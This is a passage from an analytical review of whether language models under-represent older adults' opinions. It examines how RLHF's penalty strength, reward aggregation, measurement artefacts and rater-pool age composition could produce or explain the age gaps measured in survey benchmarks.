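The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each answer's right-hand side by the total for all answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, which magnifies every difference in reward.

In the earlier example, 70% of older raters and 30% of younger raters prefer answer A to answer B. The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A if the starting model gave both answers the same probability and the reward model had learned the raters' preferences exactly.

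| β | 5% older raters (A wins 32% of comparisons) | 23% older raters (A wins 39.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 1.2% |

At β = 1 the model gives A exactly as often as raters chose it, but at β = 0.1 it almost never gives A, even if older people's share of the raters matches their share of American adults. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer to another, and at β = 0.1 the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

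A proportionate rater pool therefore doesn't guarantee proportionate answers, and a low β can remove most of the benefit of a better pool. At β = 1, raising the share of older raters from 5% to 23% narrows the age gap on this question from 0.36 to 0.22. At β = 0.1, the gap is 0.40 with either pool.

When younger raters are nearly undecided, a low β has the opposite effect and makes the mix of raters matter more. If 48% of younger raters and 70% of older ones prefer A, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives A about 41% of the time when older raters make up 5% of the pool and 77% when they make up 23%. At β = 1 the figures would be 49% and 53%. A low β can greatly amplify a small difference between rater pools if that difference changes which answer most raters prefer.

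The starting model also affects the result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model reproduces raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability. If the starting model gave A only 20%, for example, the pool with 23% older raters would leave A at 14% even at β = 1. A lean from the training text could survive tuning in this way. When Xiao and colleagues compared random pairs of full replies, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, possibly because the replies differed in length.

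### Evidence that training methods narrow answers

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the penalty brought two models closer to the preferences of their reward models. Their alternative to the standard method rewards the model for spreading its probability over sensible replies. It lowered their measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both methods used the same human judgments, so the raters cannot explain the improvement.

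OpenAI's early models also fit this account. Text-davinci-003 is the only tuned davinci model that was optimised against a reward model, and it is also the one that gives near-certain answers.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because one number, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how close the model stays to its starting point. They separate the two, which in theory lets a model give answers in proportion to people's preferences, though their models worked best somewhere between that and the standard method. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. This does not contradict the formula, since in both accounts the cause is a reward that is large relative to β.

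Raising β alone can make a model solve fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model, using problems with answers a computer can check. On one task, the highest value kept the model's variety near its starting level, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems in at least one of eight tries. On a mathematical task, the same value cut that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that trained the model on its own earlier correct solutions.

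Current models also go through this kind of training, which needs no raters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, with a small β, a model trained this way will concentrate on fewer and fewer of the correct answers. That could make models' answers less varied in general, but neither study tested opinions.

The formula's exact percentages describe the end point of perfect training and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Developers may stop earlier, as Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI does. Developers can also rescale the rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

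Some of this narrowing is useful because, like a majority vote among raters, it filters out mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on about 37% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, and they attribute much of the disagreement to random error.

### Comparisons don't record how much people care

Combining many people's choices into one reward discards information even before a language model is optimised against that reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's age. They prove that, with enough data, the standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

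Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority need this information badly, but each of their choices counts the same as a choice by someone who finds it slightly annoying, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out.

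Older adults could lose in the same way, although Siththaranjan and colleagues do not study them. In an invented example, 23% of people, all of them older, gain 10 points of benefit from a reply that includes a phone number, while everyone else loses 1 point because the reply is longer. Including the phone number gives an average gain of 1.53 points, but the reply that includes it loses 77% of comparisons. The same could happen with opinions if older people care more than younger people about a subject on which the two groups disagree.

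The reward model still ranks answers by average benefit when the strength of people's preferences varies in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so more data may not help if that strength varies differently from answer to answer. They warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would favour whoever holds the most extreme ones.

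A developer can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. In one version, the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. The drop showed that an unrecorded factor was affecting the raters' choices, though the model had no information about which instructions they had followed. A developer could look for disagreements between generations in the same way.

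### Why older adults in particular?

Instructions and optimisation can explain why a tuned model gives narrow answers and why it might lean in some direction, but they don't by themselves explain why it would lean away from older adults. Optimisation works against whichever side is in the minority, and adults under 30 are a minority too. With a representative rater pool, it would often favour the opinions of middle-aged adults.

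A model that gives little variety in its answers can favour older people. If 60% of younger adults and 70% of older adults prefer answer A, a model that always answers A scores 0.60 with the younger group and 0.70 with the older group. Over a whole survey, such questions could cancel out those on which the generations disagree. In OpinionQA, the base models already had an age gap, and OpenAI's tuned models had smaller ones with the usual prompt, so there is little sign that tuning works against older adults in particular.

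A young rater pool would explain why optimisation underrepresents older adults' opinions in particular. If most raters are under 40, optimisation amplifies the preferences of a young majority, and small differences in taste could become large differences in the model's answers. In that case, the makeup of the rater pool and the optimisation method would jointly cause the underrepresentation.

The content of the instructions could be another cause. For example, most of the commercial models that Wightman and colleagues tested either supported equal rights for same-sex couples or refused to answer. If a developer's rules require either response, and older adults are more divided on the issue, the rules would create an age gap whatever the raters' ages. To show this, researchers would need to compare the rules with survey results by age on each question.

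Neutrality could have a similar effect. Suppose a model always picks the middle of five ordered answers. If younger adults split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across those answers, the model scores 0.80 with them. If older adults hold firmer views on both sides and split 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%, it scores only 0.63 with them. This would matter only if older adults choose the ends of the scale more often than younger adults do, and existing polls could show whether that is true.

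Wightman and colleagues recently found no common age pattern across ten commercial models. This is a little surprising if the models learned from similar text and similarly young raters, but differences in developers' rules and training methods could explain it. If they do, models from the same developer should resemble each other in how well they match each age group, and the pattern should change when the developer rewrites its rules.

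A more direct test would be to tune two copies of one base model, each on the choices of an AI judge that follows a different behaviour document. Researchers could then repeat the tuning with several values of β and give every copy the same survey. If the age gap changed with the document, that would suggest that the instructions contributed to it. A change with β would suggest that the optimisation did. If the gap stayed the same in every copy, it would more likely come from the base model.

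## The case that the gap is largely an artefact of measurement

A model can have an age gap even if its rater pool, training text and developers' choices haven't pulled its answers toward young people's opinions. If older adults agree with each other more than younger adults do, a model that answers at random will score lower with older adults.

### How a random model can look young

In the earlier example, older adults split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across four ordered options. A model with no opinion, which puts 25% on each option, scored 0.75 with them. Suppose younger adults split 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%.

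The quickest way to calculate the work in the alignment score is to compare running totals. After one, two and three options, the model's totals are 25%, 50% and 75%, and younger adults' are 30%, 60% and 85%. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.25. Dividing this sum by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.92 with younger adults. The age gap is 0.17, more than five times the largest in OpinionQA.

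The two groups differ in entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the options. For N options with shares p, the normalised version is

−Σ p ln p / ln N

It is 1 when every option is equally common and 0 when everyone gives the same answer. In this example, it is 0.82 for older adults and 0.98 for younger adults.

Other ways of answering without an opinion produce different age gaps from the same two groups:

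| Model's behaviour | Score with younger adults | Score with older adults | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on every option | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| Always the first option | 0.583 | 0.750 | −0.167 |
| All its probability on one option, picked at random for each question (average score) | 0.592 | 0.575 | 0.017 |

The model in the last row appears slightly closer to younger adults' opinions because older adults choose the two ends of the scale more often (55% against 45%), and the ends are further from a random pick, on average, than the middle options.

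These splits are invented, but much smaller differences between the generations would be enough to produce the real gaps. If younger adults split 70.5% to 29.5% on two-option questions and older adults split 73% to 27%, a random model would get exactly davinci's scores of 0.795 for younger adults and 0.770 for older adults. Random answering would therefore explain both the gap and why davinci matched both age groups rather poorly, while the age of web authors explains only the gap.

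### Testing 43 models on census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) that something like this explains most findings about whom models represent. They tested 43 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. They read the probability of each answer letter, as in OpinionQA, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

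People's answers were much more uneven on some questions than on others. For example, men and women are about equally common, but most people have not given birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions, and the amount of spread depended mainly on the model's size.

Part of the reason was that all the models favoured the letter A, whatever answer it stood for. This bias was strongest in small models and about equal in tuned and base models. Reversing the options on the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women. The researchers guessed that "A" was popular because many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I" instead.

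To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders for long questions and 50 for OpenAI's models, and averaged the probability of each answer. Each answer then appears under A as often as any other, so a preference for that letter cancels out.

After the correction, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question, with a normalised entropy of about 1. Tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but they were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

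The researchers then compared the models with different parts of the population. Both before and after the correction, models appeared to represent a group better when the group's answers were more evenly spread. The researchers conclude that training text and human feedback seem to have little effect on which population a model represents best.

Census questions are a poor test of opinions, though. If a prompt asks for "this person's" sex without describing anyone, an even split is a sensible answer. A model could answer that question at random and still strongly favour one side on abortion or guns.

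### Older adults in the Pew data

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with OpinionQA's Pew questions, its 60 groups and its alignment score. The groups with the most evenly split answers again scored highest. People aged 65 and over gave the least evenly split answers of any age group, and widowed people gave the least evenly split answers of any marital group. Santurkar and colleagues had listed both among the groups that every model represented poorly. The base models best matched low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, who gave the most evenly split answers within the income, ideology and religion categories.

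Older adults' answers would therefore produce an age gap even in a model that answers at random. The size of that gap is unknown because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not report the entropy of each age band. Santurkar and colleagues also considered a baseline that picks answers at random, but they left it out of their age tables. Adding it would be an easy way to check how much of a model's age gap exceeds the random baseline's, and only that excess needs an explanation in terms of opinions.

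OpinionQA's base models behave much as the entropy explanation predicts. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the four base models and AI21's tuned model all had age gaps between 0.028 and 0.031, although the models came from two companies and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Gaps this similar could easily come from the respondents, who were the same for every model, but similar training text could also produce them.

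A model that answers at random misrepresents older adults more than younger ones because older adults agree with each other more, not because the model shares young people's opinions. If a model has no lean toward the young, recruiting older raters to correct one would be pointless.

### OpenAI's tuned models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people in OpenAI's tuned models could also be an artefact, but they have much less evidence for this. They tested OpenAI's models on the census questions but could not afford to run them on the Pew questions. Three other tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, also did not fit the pattern on the Pew questions before the correction for answer order. These were the models trained with the most computing power, so the pattern may be weaker in capable chat models.

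text-davinci-003 certainly doesn't spread its answers evenly, but it could still be choosing its near-certain answers by their letter. The shuffled version of OpinionQA provides a test. If the score mainly reflected how evenly each group answers, text-davinci-003 should favour the same groups as davinci. The table compares, for three traits, a group whose answers Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to be especially even with another group. The last row compares the youngest adults with the oldest, whose answers are the least even of any age band.

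| Trait | Groups compared | Difference for davinci | Difference for text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Under $30,000 minus $100,000 or more | +0.021 | −0.018 |
| Ideology | Moderate minus liberal | +0.018 | −0.021 |
| Religion | Roman Catholic minus atheist | +0.030 | −0.023 |
| Age | 18–29 minus 65 and over | +0.031 | +0.017 |

On the first three traits, davinci better represents the group with the more even answers, while text-davinci-003 better represents the other group. Entropy alone cannot explain that reversal, so the claim that tuning barely affects which group a model represents best seems wrong for OpenAI's models. For age, however, both models better represent the group that the entropy explanation predicts.

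The shuffling was also a weaker correction than averaging over every order. Santurkar and colleagues used one random order per question, so a model that always chose A would pick a random answer each time, like the model in the last row of the earlier table. On questions with four options, such a model could produce text-davinci-003's difference of 0.069 between liberals and very conservative people only if very conservative people chose the ends of the scale about 41 percentage points more often. A difference that large is hard to believe, but one of 10 points would be enough to produce the age gap of 0.017.

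In reruns with shuffled options and with a format example, every model still matched adults under 30 better than older adults, which answers the objection that the gap is an accident of one prompt. The reruns don't answer the entropy objection, because they don't change how uneven older adults' answers are.

### Forced choices and wording

People rarely give a chatbot a lettered list of opinions to choose from. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed studies that use the political compass test and found that most force the model to choose one of the listed answers. In their own experiments, models gave substantially different answers when they were free not to choose. The answers also changed with the method of forcing a choice, the wording of the statements, and whether models could write an open-ended reply.

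*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format. It collected millions of answers, and collecting them as essays would have needed far more computing. It cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models' political lean kept the same direction across several tests. This fairly answers the charge that the political compass test is arbitrary, but a lean that is stable across questionnaires might still not appear in conversation. The finding also concerns politics, where the differences are larger than those by age.

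Prompt wording also affects results in the age studies. Liu and colleagues found that at least six of their eight prompts led to the same answer on 68.1% of questions. On 45 questions, fewer than four prompts agreed. These included questions about economic equality and sexual freedom, on which older and younger people might well disagree. Averaging the eight answers gives one number per question, but when the answers conflict, that number may be an answer the model never gave.

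Wightman and colleagues used a somewhat freer format, letting models reply in their own words and then extracting a number. In a hand check of 127 replies that were more than a bare number, the extraction was right 97.6% of the time. Their prompts still asked for a whole number on a scale, so they tested free replies to closed questions. It is still unclear whether an age gap would appear in a long conversation about retirement or religion.

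### Measures that disagree

How closely a model's answers appear to match people's also depends on how researchers collect and compare the answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models either answered immediately with a number or reasoned first. They generated text either by always taking the most probable next token or by sampling tokens at random according to their probability.

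The table shows how far Mistral's answers to the English questions were from Americans' answers. The measure is the squared difference between the average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the questions.

| | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

By the same measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. The same model can therefore seem about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

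Results also rank differently depending on the measure. The squared difference uses only average answers, while KL divergence compares whole distributions. The correlation between the two measures was 0.832 for Mistral but only 0.276 for Llama 3, and 0.465 overall. Libovický recommends using several measures and at least 100 sampled answers per question, while most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten.

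He compared countries, not age groups, so these results don't show that the measured age gap is wrong. A method that lowers every age group's score equally would leave the gap unchanged. But the gaps in OpinionQA are a few hundredths at most, so even a slightly uneven effect could erase or double them.

Comparing averages instead of full distributions doesn't solve the problem of random answers either. With the four options numbered 1 to 4, a random model's average answer is 2.5. In the worked example, younger adults average 2.25 and older adults 1.75, so the model still appears closer to younger adults. Liu and colleagues' comparison of average answers has the same weakness, although they suspect that their models had extreme preferences, such as strong atheism, rather than middling ones.

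Wightman and colleagues checked for a related problem in Europe. They calculated the scores of a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint of the scale and examined whether people who give more extreme answers get lower scores. Extreme answering did not explain their main findings, but it may explain part of the pattern for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to choose the midpoint. Those two models had the highest overall scores of the ten, 0.745 and 0.708, so some of their apparent closeness to Europeans may come from choosing the midpoint.

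### Opinions that go together

An alignment score treats each question separately, so it misses how people's opinions combine. Suppose half of older adults answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. A model that answers each question yes half the time, independently, would score a perfect 1, even though half of its pairs of answers would be combinations that no older adult gave.

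Libovický found that models tend to get these combinations wrong. He calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions go together, both among people and across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 from humans. Mistral's distance was 1.62 even in the set-up that brought its average answers closest to Americans', and its opinions fitted together more rigidly than people's do.

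The comparison of steering methods by Williams and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the average answers of ten groups, including "old people", checked which answers rose and fell together from group to group, and correlated the models' pattern with the human one. Two random halves of the human data gave a correlation of 0.999. OpinionGPT, the model tuned on each group's Reddit posts, was closer to most groups on single questions than an ordinary model told which group to imitate, but its correlation was lower, at 0.090 compared with 0.158.

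Both results suggest that alignment scores overstate how much models resemble people of any age. They provide little evidence about the age gap, because neither study reports whether the combinations are worse for older adults than for others.

### Old polls

The Pew polls in OpinionQA date from April 2017 to July 2021. A person who was 60 when they began was in the 50–64 band and is now about 69. Many of today's older adults were then in a band that the base models matched better. A new poll could show a smaller gap for the same models if people mostly keep their opinions as they age.

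The dates matter more for newer models tested on the same polls than for OpinionQA's original nine models, which come from roughly the same period. Some questions concern Covid restrictions or the effects of Donald Trump's first election, and a recent model may have learned from later arguments about both.

Models have probably seen the questions and published results of famous surveys during training, a problem Wightman and colleagues raise about the World Values Survey. The models' answers may therefore partly reflect memorization of the survey. This was one reason for using the European Social Survey, whose data were also newer.

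### Which age gaps survive

The base models' answers in OpinionQA were further from older adults' answers than from younger adults' under every prompt the researchers tried. But these gaps are weak evidence that the models had young people's opinions, because near-random answers could produce all or most of them. The gap in AI21's tuned model is weak evidence for the same reason, since its scores resemble the base models'.

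For OpenAI's tuned models, the shift toward liberals and high earners holds up against the objections much better than the age gap does. With the usual prompt, a preference for the first option could have hidden an age gap in text-davinci-003, as in the worked example. But the gap of 0.017 with shuffled options is small enough that it could instead come from older adults choosing the ends of the scale more often.

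Surveys other than Pew's give the strongest reason not to dismiss the gap altogether. Liu and colleagues found that models lean toward younger people in China as well as the United States, using different questions and a different measure. Comparing these results with those of a model that answers at random would show how much of the lean reflects opinions. In Europe, Wightman and colleagues ruled out extreme answering as the main explanation of their results, but they found no general disadvantage for older people.

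A preference for the letter A can't have caused the gaps in the five newer models that answered OpinionQA's questions, because they estimated a percentage for each answer. Estimates spread too evenly across the answers would still disadvantage older adults in the scoring, which may explain the large gap for OLMo 2, the model with the lowest scores. Mistral Large's gap is harder to dismiss as an artefact because its scores were fairly high, so a check against random answers would be most useful for that model.

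## Do older and younger raters prefer different answers?

The ages of a model's raters matter only if older raters would have chosen different answers. Several large datasets now record raters' ages, and most of the differences they show between age groups are small. The clearest difference is in which chatbots people prefer for everyday questions. There is much less evidence about religion, family and politics, where a difference between generations would matter most for a test like OpinionQA.

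### Choosing between chatbots

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found a larger effect for age than for ethnicity or politics. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once about a topic they chose, for at least three turns, then picked the better model or declared a tie. They covered 28 models and grouped participants into the age bands 18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over.

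On average, a model's rank in an age band was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

A young Asian Democrat's preference for a model could be related to age, ethnicity or politics. To separate these effects, Petrova and colleagues gave each model a general skill score, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political group. If young people of every party and ethnicity favour the same model, that preference counts as an effect of age. The analysis did not include education or gender, so some of the age effect could come from those.

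Ranks can also make a small difference look large. In the formula that Petrova and colleagues used, the odds that one model beats another are e^(2η), where η is the first model's advantage in skill for a given rater. With 10% of comparisons tied, an advantage of 0.05 means winning 47% of comparisons and losing 43%. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a lead this small could move a model several places.

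Older people declared ties more often than the youngest band, 12.5% compared with 9.7%. When the question was which model performed the task better, the figures were 39% and 32%. A tie doesn't favour either answer, so the same number of comparisons would provide slightly less information about older raters' preferences.

About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and another 10.5% sought personal advice. Health was the most common subject, followed by sports. So although the results are good evidence that age affects which chatbot people like, they provide little evidence about whether older raters reward different opinions. Older people may also have asked about different topics, and some models may be better at those.

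*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares each age group's ranking of persuasiveness with the ranking from all raters. Agreement was 0.98 for people aged 18–30, 0.93 for those aged 61–70 and 0.78 for those over 70. Much of this decline with age could be noise, because agreement closely tracked group size and small samples produce noisier rankings. The oldest group had only 58 people, with three ratings each.

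### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Age made little difference when people chose between two courses of action. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 short requests for advice. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being equally afraid. For each request, ten people chose the better of two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness.

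The table shows how often each age group favoured the action that showed the trait.

| Trait | 18–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 48% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

The rates for the youngest and oldest groups differ by two to five points. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across age groups. The study had 550 raters, but the published table gives no count of those aged 65 and over. Raters aged 55 and over supplied 4,833 of the roughly 22,400 ratings in the table.

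These averages could hide disagreements about particular situations. If older people recommended assertiveness more often than younger people with neighbours but less often with employers, the two groups' overall rates could still be equal. The requests are also about everyday conduct, and the generations may agree more about that than about abortion or religion.

The models also differed from people of all ages in how much their answers varied. When people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers to the same request agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average.

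### Judging whether a reply is safe

The DICES data record judgments about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed judgments by 252 raters in the United States and India on 1,340 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation, so the data show how different people react to the same reply.

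In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Among raters from Generation X or older, 67% called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of those from Generation Z. The gap between Black and white raters was much larger (70% compared with 36%). Only 104 people rated this conversation, so a 12-point difference between two of the three age groups could easily be chance. Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

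Across the whole dataset, they conclude that age, gender, ethnicity and the severity of the content all affect safety judgments, often in combination. The strongest combined effects they highlight involve ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. DICES can't show what people over 65 think because its oldest category (117 raters) covers Generation X and everyone older, and the youngest members of Generation X were in their early forties in 2023.

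### Group averages and individual taste

Two people of the same age can disagree more than the average older and younger person do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is useful for studying this because it links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. It includes 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 106 (7%) were 65 or over.

Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

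In 40 cases, different people rated the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one model answered "yes" to "Does God exist?", three people gave it 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, one person received identical answers from two or more models, and the scores differed by only about 6 points. Many of these messages were greetings, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the differences between people are not mainly due to careless use of the slider. Kirk and colleagues found only very minor differences in scores between demographic groups.

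Researchers use multilevel models to separate a group's influence from differences between individuals. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied them to eight datasets of safety judgments, including PRISM and part of DICES. Their simplest model for ratings on a scale is

rating = average + rater effect + item effect + error

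The rater effect is how strict or lenient a person is in general, and the item effect is how bad a piece of content is. The researchers then add age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model. If older people are generally stricter, age will account for some of what had looked like individual strictness, and the remaining variation between raters will shrink.

Accounting for all the demographic traits together reduced the variation between raters by an average of 5.25%, so nearly all of it remained. The traits still help to predict ratings, since adding them significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. Saakyan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a rater's own behaviour or moral values predicted safety ratings better than demographic traits did. When they asked language models to stand in for raters from different cultural backgrounds, the models' predictions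 were unreliable.

A small share of variance can still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose the whole 5.25% came from a difference between two equally large age groups, with the older one stricter. If strictness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen older rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen younger one about 63% of the time. Age would be a poor guide to any one person's judgment, but group averages matter more for preference tuning because a standard reward model learns from everyone's choices at once.

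General strictness, however, would not affect a comparison between two answers. If an older rater scores both answers ten points lower, the same answer still scores higher. Older raters change the reward only if they rank the answers differently, and a model that measures only their overall strictness can't detect that.

PRISM records which answer each person preferred, but it includes only 106 older adults. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 participants, the ranking of the leading models changed considerably from sample to sample. A ranking based on the older adults alone would be similarly unstable. Nearly everyone also rated answers to their own messages, so a difference between age groups could come from what they asked rather than from which kinds of answers they prefer.

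Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when only some people choose a model for everyone. When the choosers all came from one group, such as men or white people, they tended to pick models that suited others less well. For age, the simulation had people aged 45 and over choose, and measured how well the choice suited those under 45. It did not test younger people choosing for older people, which is closer to the situation in early rater pools.

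### Subjects on which the generations might disagree

We can't infer much about age differences in opinions from how older and younger raters choose between recipes or explanations. Only about 8% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content, so most comparisons in ordinary preference data probably depend on accuracy, helpfulness and style.

PRISM covers contentious subjects better because participants had to bring up some of them. Older people started more conversations about elections and travel than younger people, even after adjusting for gender, ethnicity, religion, region of birth and the type of conversation. Raters' ages can therefore affect which subjects a model is trained on.

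Raters can choose only among the answers they see, which may be too similar to reveal their preferences. For example, when someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, one rater might prefer a reply that refers to faith and another a secular reply. If every reply shown is secular, the data will not include the first rater's preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and show that the problem is common.

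Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected some of these replies to express contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models tested gave mostly secular answers that emphasised individual autonomy when they replied in English.

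When a model produced four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained with common methods on PRISM's original replies barely learned to prefer traditional values, even when an AI judge consistently chose the more traditional reply.

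This complicates the argument that young raters cause the gap. If older people care more about religion and tradition, ordinary preference data might not show it, even when older people are among the raters. So a small age difference in such data doesn't prove that the generations want the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues have released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, in which the replies vary more than usual. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, and part of the dataset is balanced by age. Researchers could use it to check whether older people choose traditional replies more often when they have the option.

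### Older people who join online panels

Older adults on a website such as Prolific have chosen to do paid tasks online, which many older adults would not do. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are active internet users who chose to take part. By late 2023, 84% of their participants of all ages had used a language model, either directly or inside another product. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 49% of American adults used chatbots, although Pew's question was narrower.

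The religion and marital status of PRISM's participants matter too. About half were not religious, and only 21 of the 1,500 were widowed. PRISM matched its samples in the United States and Britain to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, which doesn't correct for religion or widowhood.

Such selection could hide an age difference. Suppose the 23% of older Americans who use chatbots choose answer A half the time, as younger people do, while the other 77% would choose it 65% of the time. A panel of only chatbot users would show no age difference, but older adults as a whole would choose A about 62% of the time.

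The bias could also go the other way, for example if older panel members were more suspicious of chatbots than other people their age, but that seems less likely since they volunteered to talk to one. None of these studies compares older panel members with older people who never joined a panel, so the size of the bias is unknown.

For a developer who recruits from the same websites, the difference between older and younger panel members is still the relevant one, because it indicates how much the training data would change if the developer hired more of the older people available there. It doesn't show what would happen if the developer included older adults who don't use such sites.

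### How large the effect could be

The age mix of a rater pool matters most when the pool is closely divided, so the table starts with a pool that has 5% older raters and is evenly split between answers A and B. It shows what happens when the older raters' share rises to 23%, if they favour A more than younger raters do. The last column assumes a weak penalty in the optimisation step (β = 0.1) and a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

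| Difference between older and younger raters | Example | Comparisons won by A | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Impulsiveness in everyday advice | 50.4% | 54% |
| 5 points | Empathy in everyday advice | 50.9% | 59% |
| 12 points | One conversation in DICES | 52.2% | 70% |
| 40 points | The invented example used earlier | 57.2% | 95% |

Under these conditions, even a five-point difference could noticeably change a model's answers. But if 70% of the original pool preferred B, none of the differences in the table would make A the majority choice.

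On everyday advice, adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over appear to differ by about two to five points on average. Preferences between chatbots differ more clearly with age, but the published ranks can't be converted into a difference in percentage points. On safety, the 12-point difference comes from a single conversation and may be due to chance.

The data don't rule out much larger differences on religion, family and politics. Older people are on average more religious and more conservative, and this presumably sometimes affects which answers they prefer. But few ordinary comparisons concern these subjects, and the replies being compared often don't differ in the values that divide generations. A lack of older raters could therefore plausibly cause small shifts in tone and in closely balanced judgments. It is less likely to explain a broad gap in survey opinions, unless the training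 data included many more comparisons involving values than InstructGPT's did.

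## Does changing the raters, the prompt or the training data close the gap?

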